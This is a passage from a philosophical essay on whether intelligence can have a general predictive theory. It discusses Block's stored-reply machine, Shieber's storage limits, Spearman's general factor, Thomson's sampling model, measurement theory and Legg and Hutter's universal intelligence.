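This is a good answer to anyone who says that calling something intelligent predicts nothing. But the assumption that the computer wants to win predicts some things better than others, and it yields few numerical predictions. A player can't use it to work out which of five reasonable moves the computer will choose, or how often the computer will blunder.

The intentional stance also gives little guidance about unfamiliar situations, as Rohin Shah argued in the comments on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). Shah accepted the stance as an account of what people mean by "agent". But he asked why treating an AI system as an agent should keep working in situations that differ in some important way from those already observed, if all the evidence for doing so comes from the observed ones. jbkjr replied that one could insist on predictions that do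 carry over. Both agreed that making such predictions would require an account of the system that closely follows the real causes of its behaviour, and therefore assumptions about how the system is built and how it learns.

### Block's machine of stored replies

A separate dispute is whether the mechanism matters to intelligence itself. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, illustrates the two sides with fluency in Italian and a cold. Nobody can fake fluency through an hour of perfect Italian, because speaking that way is being fluent, but a child can fake a cold, because a real cold requires a germ as well as symptoms. People who accept the Turing test think intelligence is like fluency, while people who reject it think intelligence, like a cold, depends on what causes the outward signs.

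The most famous argument for the germ dates from 1981, when Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, set out to refute the idea that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He imagined a machine that has this capacity and plainly isn't intelligent. It works like this:

1. Programmers list every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because English has finitely many typable words.
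2. They keep only the series that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write them as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

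The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

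Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored conversations, rule intelligence out. The processing doesn't have to be human. Suppose people met Martians who wrote good books and made good films, and psychologists then found that Martian minds worked on quite different principles from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason.

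A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, responds that the machine's linguistic behaviour is at fault, not its inner processes. That is hard to maintain for conversations of up to an hour, since Block stipulates that the programmers have provided a sensible reply to everything. The machine runs out of replies when the hour ends, but Block answers that people run out too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

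The more obvious objection is that the machine would have to store too many conversations. Block takes an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, so there would be (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations to store. The programmers could save space by arranging the conversations as a branching tree, with one stored reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences would then add branches, but there would still be about 10^750 of them, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

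### How long a conversation a table could hold

Shieber grants the logical point and asks what a machine in the real universe could do. Written English carries about five bits of information per word. That means the number of likely conversations doubles five times with each additional word, so a conversation of n words has about 2^(5n) versions. A machine that looks up its replies needs room for all of them. Turning this around, a store of N bits can cover conversations of at most

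n = log₂(N) / 5 words.

Shieber finds the largest possible N by supposing that a machine could store one bit in every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, the scale below which current physics gives no way to store anything. That is 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected any given place has a volume of at most 10^79 cubic metres, which gives 10^184 bits, and Shieber rounds this up to 10^200. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is about 664, and dividing by five gives about 130 words, or 140 with Shieber's rounding, which a person can speak in less than a minute.

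A store the size of the universe would also be far too slow, since signals from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, therefore limits the store to a size that a signal could cross during the conversation, and adds some less extreme cases.

| Size of the store | Longest conversation it could cover |
|---|---|
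| The accessible universe, ignoring signal delays | About 140 words, under a minute |
| The same, with 1,000 more zeros on the number of bits | About 800 words, around four minutes |
| As large as signals allow, at one bit per smallest cube | About 27 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | About 5.6 seconds |

The results barely depend on the assumptions because the number of possible conversations grows so quickly with their length. A machine with a million times the storage could handle conversations only four words longer. Shieber concludes that memorising machines are no objection to the Turing test, because the longest test any of them could pass is too short to count as a Turing test.

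The same formula applies to existing AI systems. A system with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, enough for a lookup table covering conversations of about nine words. If such a system talks sensibly for an hour about any topic the judge chooses, it isn't looking up whole conversations.

A program that behaves intelligently might still be doing something unimpressive. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program of the 1960s. That program looked for key words, so a remark containing "father" might produce "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It was only about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Shieber's arithmetic rules out a program that relies only on a table of stored conversations,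 but not every mixture of memory and tricks. This is one reason some researchers prefer measures based on learning efficiency.

Block is therefore right about the concept of intelligence, but Shieber is right about machines that anyone could build, and these matter more for the No Model View. A theory of intelligence only has to cover systems that exist or could exist, so it can ignore a table larger than the universe.

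### From tested cases to untested ones

Shieber (2007) also directly answers the claim that past performance can't support predictions. If someone throws 100 darts at random at a board that is partly red and partly black, and 75 land on red, then red almost certainly covers more than half of the board, including the places that no dart has hit.

The same reasoning works for conversations. Suppose a system counts as having a general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible series of remarks. A tester picks k series at random, and the system does well on more than three quarters of them. The probability that a system without the capacity would do this is less than

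e^(−k/16).

That chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000 tests. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the mechanism. Opinion pollsters and factory inspectors use much the same reasoning, which gives numerical predictions about cases nobody has observed.

The guarantee covers only the set of problems that the sample was drawn from. A system that solves 750 of 1,000 problems drawn at random from a book of algebra exercises will probably solve about three quarters of the rest of the book. The guarantee doesn't extend to geometry, or to algebra problems that someone designs to be misleading. Human judges don't draw their questions at random from all possible conversations. Shieber discusses the "cooked demo", in which the tester sticks to topics that the programmers have prepared for, and the transcript impresses people who don't know how the questions were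 chosen.

A record of performance supports good predictions about new cases when they come from the same pool as the old ones, so the argument from behaviour is wrong to rule out all such predictions. The argument is much stronger for new kinds of case, which are what people most want to know about when they ask what a more intelligent machine would do.

Testing more kinds of behaviour reduces the number of mechanisms that could explain it. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, points out that there are many ways to build something that plays chess, but fewer ways to build something that also does everything else a person can do. Harnad would extend the test from typed messages to a robot that has to deal with the physical world, and from one evening to a lifetime. Even then, more than one mechanism might fit. But Harnad notes that physics has the same problem, because two different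 theories could in principle explain all the data there will ever be. Physicists still predict a great deal, so rival explanations alone can't make prediction impossible.

### What chemistry does for solubility

Solubility is another property that people first knew only by its effects. Calling salt soluble in water means that it dissolves if put in water. There is a predictive theory of solubility, so judging a property by behaviour does not rule out such a theory.

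Yet chemists can calculate solubility in cases they have never tried. Barium sulfate, the white powder that patients swallow before some X-rays, is a crystal of barium ions and sulfate ions, which are electrically charged particles. In water, ions leave the crystal at a steady rate, and they rejoin it at a rate that depends on how often a barium ion meets a sulfate ion. The two rates balance when the concentrations of the two ions, multiplied together, reach a fixed value:

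[Ba²⁺] × [SO₄²⁻] ≈ 1.1 × 10^−10 (in moles per litre, at 25 °C)

In pure water the barium and sulfate concentrations are equal, so each is the square root of 1.1 × 10^−10, or about 0.00001 moles per litre. If the water already contains 0.01 moles per litre of sulfate from another salt, the barium concentration can reach only 1.1 × 10^−10 / 0.01, or about 0.00000001 moles per litre, so roughly a thousand times less of the powder dissolves. Allowing for the attraction between dissolved ions makes the calculated reduction somewhat smaller. Someone who had only watched barium sulfate dissolve in pure water would have had no reason to expect this.

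The theory has limits, and chemists' estimates of a newly designed drug's solubility are often wrong by a factor of several. But the example shows how a disposition becomes predictable. Watching more powders dissolve wouldn't have been enough, because chemists needed to know what the ions were doing. The same account of ions then applied to solutions nobody had mixed.

Turing gave a small example of the same thing in a machine. A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn each second unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its three positions. Someone watching only the lamp has to guess at the mechanism, but someone with a table of which position follows which can predict every future flash from the starting position and the movements of the lever. Turing reckoned that the computer at Manchester in 1950 had about 2^165,000 possible states, far too many to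 list in a table, so predicting it in practice would take a shorter description of what it was doing.

### Looking inside AI systems

For intelligence, an account of the processes that produce intelligent behaviour would play the role of chemistry. Researchers can't yet give one for brains. They have better access to AI systems, where they can read every weight, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the weights compute.

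Its clearest successes involve very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, as a clock does with 12. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had apparently memorised the sums it was trained on. Much later, it quite suddenly began to get the others right too. The researchers examined its weights and found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotating around a circle. This mechanism had been growing for some time before the network's scores on new sums improved.

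The experiment is a small, real version of the contrast that Block drew. A network that has memorised the answers and one that rotates angles behave alike on the training sums, so that behaviour can't show which will succeed on new sums. At least in this case, researchers could tell the two apart by examining their weights and predict which would succeed.

Large AI systems are much harder to analyse. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. Asked how it had done the sum, the system described carrying the one, the method taught in schools, so its explanation was a poor guide to how it had worked. The researchers also reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried,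 and each success explained how the system handled one particular prompt. Such explanations are far from enough to calculate how often a system will succeed at an unfamiliar kind of task.

Interpretability could explain each AI system it studies completely and still not provide a general theory of intelligence. Intelligent beings may have little in common inside, as Block's Martians illustrate. Salt and sugar also dissolve differently, since salt breaks up into ions in water and sugar does not. Chemists can treat both with one theory because they can calculate the energy and disorder of every solution in the same way. Nobody has found comparable quantities that would let one theory cover a chess program, a crow and a composer.

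## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

One argument for the No Model View is that intelligence is many capacities without a common measure, so no theory could predict how much of it a system will have. On this view, dogs, people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. A phrase like "dog-level AI" requires such a scale, as does a chart that shows AI systems overtaking people.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the two sides of this dispute intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism. Realists make three claims:

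- a single, universal computational process constitutes intelligence in every system;
- scientists can discover this process;
- researchers can meaningfully rank systems by how closely they approximate it.

Pluralists think that intelligence consists of several processes, that each makes sense only in the environment it developed for, and that comparing the intelligence of different systems is therefore impossible or meaningless.

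AI researchers seldom state either view, but they often rely on one when they interpret results. When larger AI systems improve on many tests at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at their own tests. A researcher could also hold a mixed position, believing in a universal process but still testing each ability separately because nobody has a usable universal scale.

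### The desert ant

Desert ants search for food on ground with almost no landmarks. An ant tracks how far and in which directions it has walked, and uses this to head straight home. If it walks 40 metres east and then 30 metres north, for example, its nest is 50 metres away, about 37 degrees south of due west. This method, called path integration, would work badly in a forest, where obstacles block the straight route and an animal does better to remember landmarks. Oldenburg and colleagues see a dilemma here for realists. Either there is no best way to navigate, or the best way depends on the surroundings and so isn't universal.

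Realists can reply that ants and people have different solutions to the same problem of finding a good route under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that the "problem" exists only in the mind of the observer, who imposes a human goal on the ant. To support this answer, the paper says that the ants merely follow chemical gradients, which contradicts its own account of path integration. The ants' behaviour also favours the realists. If an experimenter moves an ant that is about to go home, it walks the distance and direction that would have taken it home from its old position. The ant seems to be keeping track of a route home, regardless of how observers describe it.

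Even if ants and people both solve route-finding problems, this gives realists little support, because a single scale of intelligence would also have to compare finding routes with recognising faces and writing poems.

Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism also has a problem. If intelligence is any strategy that lets a creature cope with its surroundings, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest other properties might then be more useful to study, such as how dangerous a system is to others or how efficiently it works.

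Researchers could give up the word "intelligence" and still make predictions. Pluralists accept that mathematics can describe ant navigation and human planning separately, and deny only that one framework unifies them. But a general theory doesn't need a single quantity. The ideal gas law, for example, relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas without combining them into one score. At most, then, the argument from many capacities rules out a theory with one scale. To rule out every general theory, pluralists would also have to show that no laws connect the capacities.

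### How the weights decide a ranking

Suppose a tester scores two AI systems out of 10 on two abilities and then averages the scores.

| System | First ability | Second ability | Average with equal weights | Average if the second ability counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.75 |

X is ahead with equal weights, but Y is ahead if the second ability counts three times as much as the first. The two tie when the first ability gets three sevenths of the weight. The scores give no reason to prefer one set of weights over another. The result also depends on the formula: if the tester multiplies the two scores instead of averaging them, Y wins by 30 to 27 even with equal weights.

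Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think this problem can't be solved for general intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when the range of goals and environments is broader. To turn this into a number, someone would have to list every type of task, decide how much each one matters and choose a formula for combining the results. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, but another about as plausible would give a very different score. It isn't obvious what to put on the list either. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, so leaving out vision would exclude much of what human brains do. If vision is included, someone has to decide how much it counts relative to verbal puzzles.

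Weights are less arbitrary when they serve a definite purpose. Statisticians compiling a consumer price index weight the prices of bread, rent and shoes by how much households spend on each. A hospital could similarly compare AI systems by weighting each task by the hours its staff spend on it. A law firm would use other weights and might rank the same systems differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they say general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

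Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A third system that scored 10 and 7 would beat both X and Y however the tester weighted the two abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such a machine would likewise outscore people under almost any choice of weights.

The case for a single scale of intelligence depends partly on how strongly abilities correlate. If abilities were independent, the chance that one of two systems led on both of two abilities would be 1 in 2, but the chance that one led on all of ten abilities would be only 1 in 512. If abilities rose and fell together, one system would lead on every ability much more often, and the weight given to each ability would matter less.

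### The general factor in human test scores

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* calls this one of the most replicated findings in psychology.

The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a further pattern, which Spearman (1904) reported in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He compared schoolchildren's marks in several subjects with their ability to tell musical pitches apart. These are the correlations of two of the subjects with four other measures:

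| | English | Mathematics | Telling pitches apart | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Each number in the Classics row is slightly larger than the one below it, by a factor of between 1.02 and 1.16. Spearman had an explanation for why the factor stayed so nearly constant. Suppose that all the tests depend on one general ability, g, and have nothing else in common. The correlation r between any two tests, i and j, is then the product of their separate correlations with g:

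r(i, j) = r(i, g) × r(j, g)

Every number in the Classics row would have the correlation between Classics and g as a factor, and every number in the French row would have the correlation between French and g as a factor. Dividing one row by the other would therefore give the same ratio in each column, apart from errors due to the small number of children.

Psychologists now call g the general factor, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests, and it helps predict school achievement, job performance, income and lifespan. If g accounts for half the variance in each of two tests, each test correlates with g at √0.5, or about 0.71, and the two tests correlate with each other at 0.71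 × 0.71, or about 0.5.

### Thomson's dice

Godfrey Thomson accepted the pattern but did not think it proved that a general ability exists. He argued this with dice in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916). Someone throws a handful of dice and adds up the score, then rethrows half of them and adds up all the dice again. Over many repetitions, the first and second totals have a correlation of one half, because half of the dice keep their scores.

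Thomson then designed ten imaginary tests for a class of 36 imaginary boys. Each boy's ten scores came from a throw of 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test only and the other 36 towards several. No die counted towards more than five of the ten tests, so there was no general factor. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice and worked out the correlations. Spearman's own criterion, which should be close to 1 if there is a general factor, averaged 1.04.

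Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps on purpose. Thomson agreed that he had, but said Spearman's method still could not distinguish such an arrangement from a general factor. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, since the mathematics did not settle the question.

In later versions, Thomson left the overlaps to chance. Imagine that a mind contains 100 small independent elements, such as habits, skills and pieces of knowledge, which vary from person to person. Each test draws on 50 of them at random. The correlation between two tests follows in three steps:

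1. The first test uses half of all the elements, so on average it also uses half of the second test's 50. The two tests share 25.
2. If each element contributes one unit of variance, each test has a variance of 50, and the variance they share is 25.
3. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, or 25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5.

That is the same correlation as in the example with g, although no single ability underlies both scores. With ten tests of this kind, each element has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in all ten, so there is at least a 90 per cent chance that no element is in every test. Tests that draw on different numbers of elements also fit Spearman's pattern. If one test uses 80 elements and another uses 20, they share 16 on average, and the correlation is 16 / √(80 × 20) = 0.4. This equals √0.8 × √0.2, a product of one number for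 each test, as in Spearman's formula.

Correlations alone therefore can't decide between the two explanations. *Measuring mental capacity* calls them statistically indistinguishable, though they give "radically different interpretations of how the brain works". *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) tentatively suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead. In a model with only a few factors, people's expected scores lie on a line, a plane or another flat space with few dimensions, but they may not if the model has more elements than tests.

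Oldenburg and colleagues compare the dispute over g to the one between realists and pluralists, but Thomson's theory doesn't belong wholly to either side. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that an element which could contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson had only divided g into parts. The argument has some merit. In the example with 100 elements, a person's total over all of them has a correlation of 50 / √(50 × 100), or about 0.71, with each test, exactly as g does. But the total is a sum of separate causes, not a cause itself. If training improved ten of the elements, scores would rise only on tests that used those ten, whereas an increase in a single general ability would raise scores on every test that depended on it.

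Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, use thermometers and economic indexes to explain the distinction between a common cause and a summary. A set of cheap thermometers will give correlated readings because the temperature affects them all. An economic index summarises how companies are doing, but a rise in the index doesn't make them prosper. The general factor could be a common cause of test scores, like the temperature, or a summary of them, like the index.

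Van der Maas and colleagues also describe a third explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities help each other to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. In a simple version with two abilities, each one stops growing when it reaches its own natural limit, K, plus a fraction M of the other ability:

x₁ = K₁ + M x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + M x₁

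If the two limits vary equally from child to child and are unrelated, the correlation between the finished abilities is 2M / (1 + M²). When M is 0.2, the correlation is about 0.38, even though the differences between children have no single source.

Each explanation has its critics. Psychologists have studied g for a century without agreeing on what it is. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, which is hard to reconcile with Thomson's theory. One critic of mutualism expected the correlations to build up over childhood if the theory were true, but g seems to be stable from about the age of three. Mutualism's defenders dispute this objection. Van der Maas and colleagues think all three explanations might be partly right. The correlations don't show that a single process underlies human intelligence, so realists can't simply point to g as evidence that one underlies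 all intelligence.

### Order without quantity

Even if a single general ability existed, it might not be a quantity. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) begins with a remark by Binet, who constructed the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon. Binet wrote that the scale did not, properly speaking, measure intelligence, but gave "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for use in America, underlined this phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it.

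Michell answers that things can have an order without differing in amount. The categories human, primate, mammal, vertebrate and animal run in order from the most specific to the most general. But humans differ from other primates in a different way than primates differ from other mammals, so it makes no sense to ask which difference is larger. Michell calls this a heterogeneous order and argues that ability tests produce one too. An easy question on a mathematics test might need addition, a harder one fractions and the hardest algebra. A child who can do all three is ahead of one who can only add, but the step from addition to fractions is not some number of times the size of the step from fractions to algebra.

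To show that intelligence is a quantity, researchers would have to establish at least three things. The first is that its levels have a consistent order, which *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* describes as a prerequisite for quantity. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. Some natural definitions of "more intelligent" fail at this point. Suppose it means "better at most tasks", and three systems have these scores:

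| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B beats A on two tasks out of three, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two, so none of them ranks first.

Researchers would also have to show that the differences between levels are all of one kind, so that any two differences are either equal or one is larger. The differences would also have to add up, with a unit that stays the same size along the whole scale. Length meets these requirements, because a metre added to ten metres is the same increase as a metre added to a hundred.

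Correlations between test scores don't establish that intelligence is a quantity. Michell argues that a good fit between the scores and a statistical model doesn't establish it either, because a heterogeneous order, combined with some careless mistakes by test takers, could produce scores that fit just as well. Regular laws would be better evidence. Suppose researchers could calculate a text's difficulty from its wording, before anyone had read it. If raising a reader's ability and the text's difficulty by the same number of units always left comprehension unchanged, from nursery rhymes to legal contracts, it would be reasonable to think that the units represented real amounts. *Causal Rasch models*, a reply to Michell by measurement researchers, compares a test of English reading with a medical thermometer. It accepts Michell's account of measurement but objects to Michell's later diagnosis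 of the whole field as pathological.

Michell's own example of ice, water and steam shows a gap in the argument. The three differ in kind, yet temperature is a quantity. Addition and algebra might likewise differ in kind while some underlying ability varies only in amount. Michell would reply that nobody has identified such an ability apart from the skills themselves, and that the burden of proof is on those who claim to measure it. That seems fair, but it supports only the claim that no quantitative theory exists yet.

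For many purposes it doesn't matter whether intelligence is a quantity. Binet thought that his classification was "equivalent to a measure" for practical needs, and Michell agrees that most decisions based on test scores use only the order. A school can find the ten pupils who most need help by ranking them, without any units. But a forecast that machine intelligence will double every year requires units, because a ranking can't show that one level of intelligence is twice another.

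### Familiar and strange intelligence

The general factor, whatever explains it, was found in people, so Pinker's doubt about applying human scores to machines extends to it. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from 2014, adds that g describes how human abilities vary together, not how general they are. Commenters argued over whether there could be a "sports quotient". One wrote that a 150-pound person would beat a 500-pound person at nearly every sport, and another replied that Olympic athletes have a wide range of body types. They can both be right, because how strongly abilities correlate depends on who is in the sample. A general factor found in schoolchildren might be weaker among mathematicians.

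The post also gives a reason why developers might build machines with very uneven abilities. In its example, AI systems are rated from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and a system's power is the three scores multiplied together. A system that scores 10 on all three has a power of 1,000, while a specialist that scores 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If both took the same effort to build, anyone who wanted power would build the specialist.

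The history of AI suggests that human abilities are a poor guide to the order in which machines acquire theirs. Almost any person who plays chess like a grandmaster can also hold a conversation and follow a recipe. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could do neither. Later AI systems wrote fluent essays but miscounted the letters in a word. Anyone who used chess or essay-writing to place these machines on a human scale would have misjudged much of what else they could do. This is a good reason not to expect AI to pass through "dog level" on its way to "human level". Machine abilities could still have an order of their own, and some researchers have found general factors in the test scores of AI systems.

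Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman performance in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. In their main example, image recognition, researchers found that changes too small for people to notice could make an AI system confidently mislabel a picture. Some critics concluded that such systems had not learned what the labels meant, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the systems were responding consistently to features that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone, though nobody takes them as proof that people lack general intelligence.

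They conclude that a single bizarre mistake doesn't show that an AI system is unintelligent, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad abilities. This weakens predictions based on one test, but not predictions like Shieber's, which are based on a large random sample of tasks.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence seems general only because people can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess compared with other people, but inexpensive programs play far better. On this view, all humans are bad at chess, including Carlsen, though he is much less bad than other people.

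Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have so little of these that people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Both points can be true, since the first is about an idealised brain and the second about an actual one. The limits of the actual system are more relevant for predicting what people or machines will do.

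Goldfeder and colleagues still want a single measure, and propose judging AI systems by how fast they learn new, useful tasks. This has the same problem as averaging test scores, because somebody has to decide how much weight each task gets. If one system learns chess in an hour and laundry in a hundred hours, while another takes ten hours for each, which one learns faster depends on those weights. The weights would have to come from a definition of usefulness, which the paper leaves open.

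### Ngo's comparison with size

Some people think these arguments prove too much. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) published a parody on 1 April, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, that "proves" no machine can ever be larger than a human. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning. It might refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", and any machine will surely be larger than people on some of these measures and smaller on others. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

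Richard Ngo, who introduced the phrase "realism about rationality", cites the parody in an interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Ngo says that no single criterion makes one thing bigger than another, but that it still makes sense to talk about machines that are bigger than humans and, in roughly the same way, machines that are more intelligent. He calls a single scale of intelligence "a good first approximation", mainly because making brains bigger or faster seems to make them better at many things at once.

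Like Scott Alexander's comparison with strength, Ngo's comparison works when a difference is so large that the choice of measure doesn't matter. An oil tanker, for example, is longer, taller, wider and heavier than any person. The comparison doesn't settle closer cases, such as two AI systems that are good at different things. Ngo's reply therefore refutes the strongest version of pluralism, which is that comparisons of intelligence are always meaningless.

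Comparing intelligence to size supports a general theory much less than it supports everyday comparisons. "Bigger" is a useful word, but the laws of physics use length, volume and mass, not bigness. To predict whether a ship will float, engineers need its mass and the volume of water it displaces. If intelligence is like size, people can sensibly say that one system has more of it than another, but any theory that predicts what the systems do will have to use other quantities.

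Ngo also hopes that a more precise concept will come along, as happened with energy after the steam engine. Energy is the best precedent for realists, because it allows heat, motion and electricity to be measured in the same unit. Physicists found the conversion rates between these forms of energy by experiment, rather than choosing weights based on how important each form was. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much mechanical work it took to warm a given amount of water by one degree, and got nearly the same answer by several methods. Nobody has found a comparable conversion rate between skill at chess and skill at conversation. In their definition of universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter instead try to set the weights by a mathematical rule that gives more weight to simpler environments.

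## Formal measures of intelligence and where they fail

The most serious counterexample to the No Model View is universal intelligence, a measure Legg and Hutter set out in full in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It is general and quantitative because it gives every possible agent, from a thermostat to a superhuman machine, a number between 0 and 1. It is less clear whether the measure predicts anything, or whether its simplicity weights are as neutral as they look.

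### The sum over all environments

An agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, guessing one head is right in only 18 per cent of rounds, while guessing two is right in 81 per cent. An agent that notices the bias and switches to guessing two therefore earns far more than an agent that keeps guessing one.

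Universal intelligence adds up an agent's results in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
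- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, which lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that serves as the programming language.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

K measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros is simple because a short program can print it in a loop, whereas a typical record of a trillion coin tosses needs a program about as long as the record itself. An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its shortest program.

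Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, then 58. Writers of intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already treat a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence.

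Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits.

| Environment | Weight | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.100 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| 5 bits | 0.031 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.028 |
| Total | | | | 0.256 | 0.228 |

A is more intelligent by this measure, although B does better in two of the three environments and has a much higher plain average (0.70 against 0.43).

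Hutter had earlier defined AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI drops the environments that conflict with its observations, weights the rest by their simplicity and by how well they predicted what it saw, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. If an observation ruled out the 2-bit environment in the example and fitted the other two equally well, the 3-bit environment would carry 80 per cent of the remaining weight and the 5-bit environment 20 per cent.

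The measure ranks some simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher than one that acts at random. It also scores higher than the chess computer Deep Blue, which would miss patterns far simpler than chess. Agents that remember more steps or plan further ahead score higher still. Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to prove which of two more complicated agents scores higher. They don't know how people would score, but suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information.

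### How the reference machine changes the ranking

A different reference machine might need 5 bits to describe the first environment in the example, 3 bits for the second and only 2 for the third. The agents behave as before, but A now scores 0.103 and B scores 0.338, so B counts as more intelligent.

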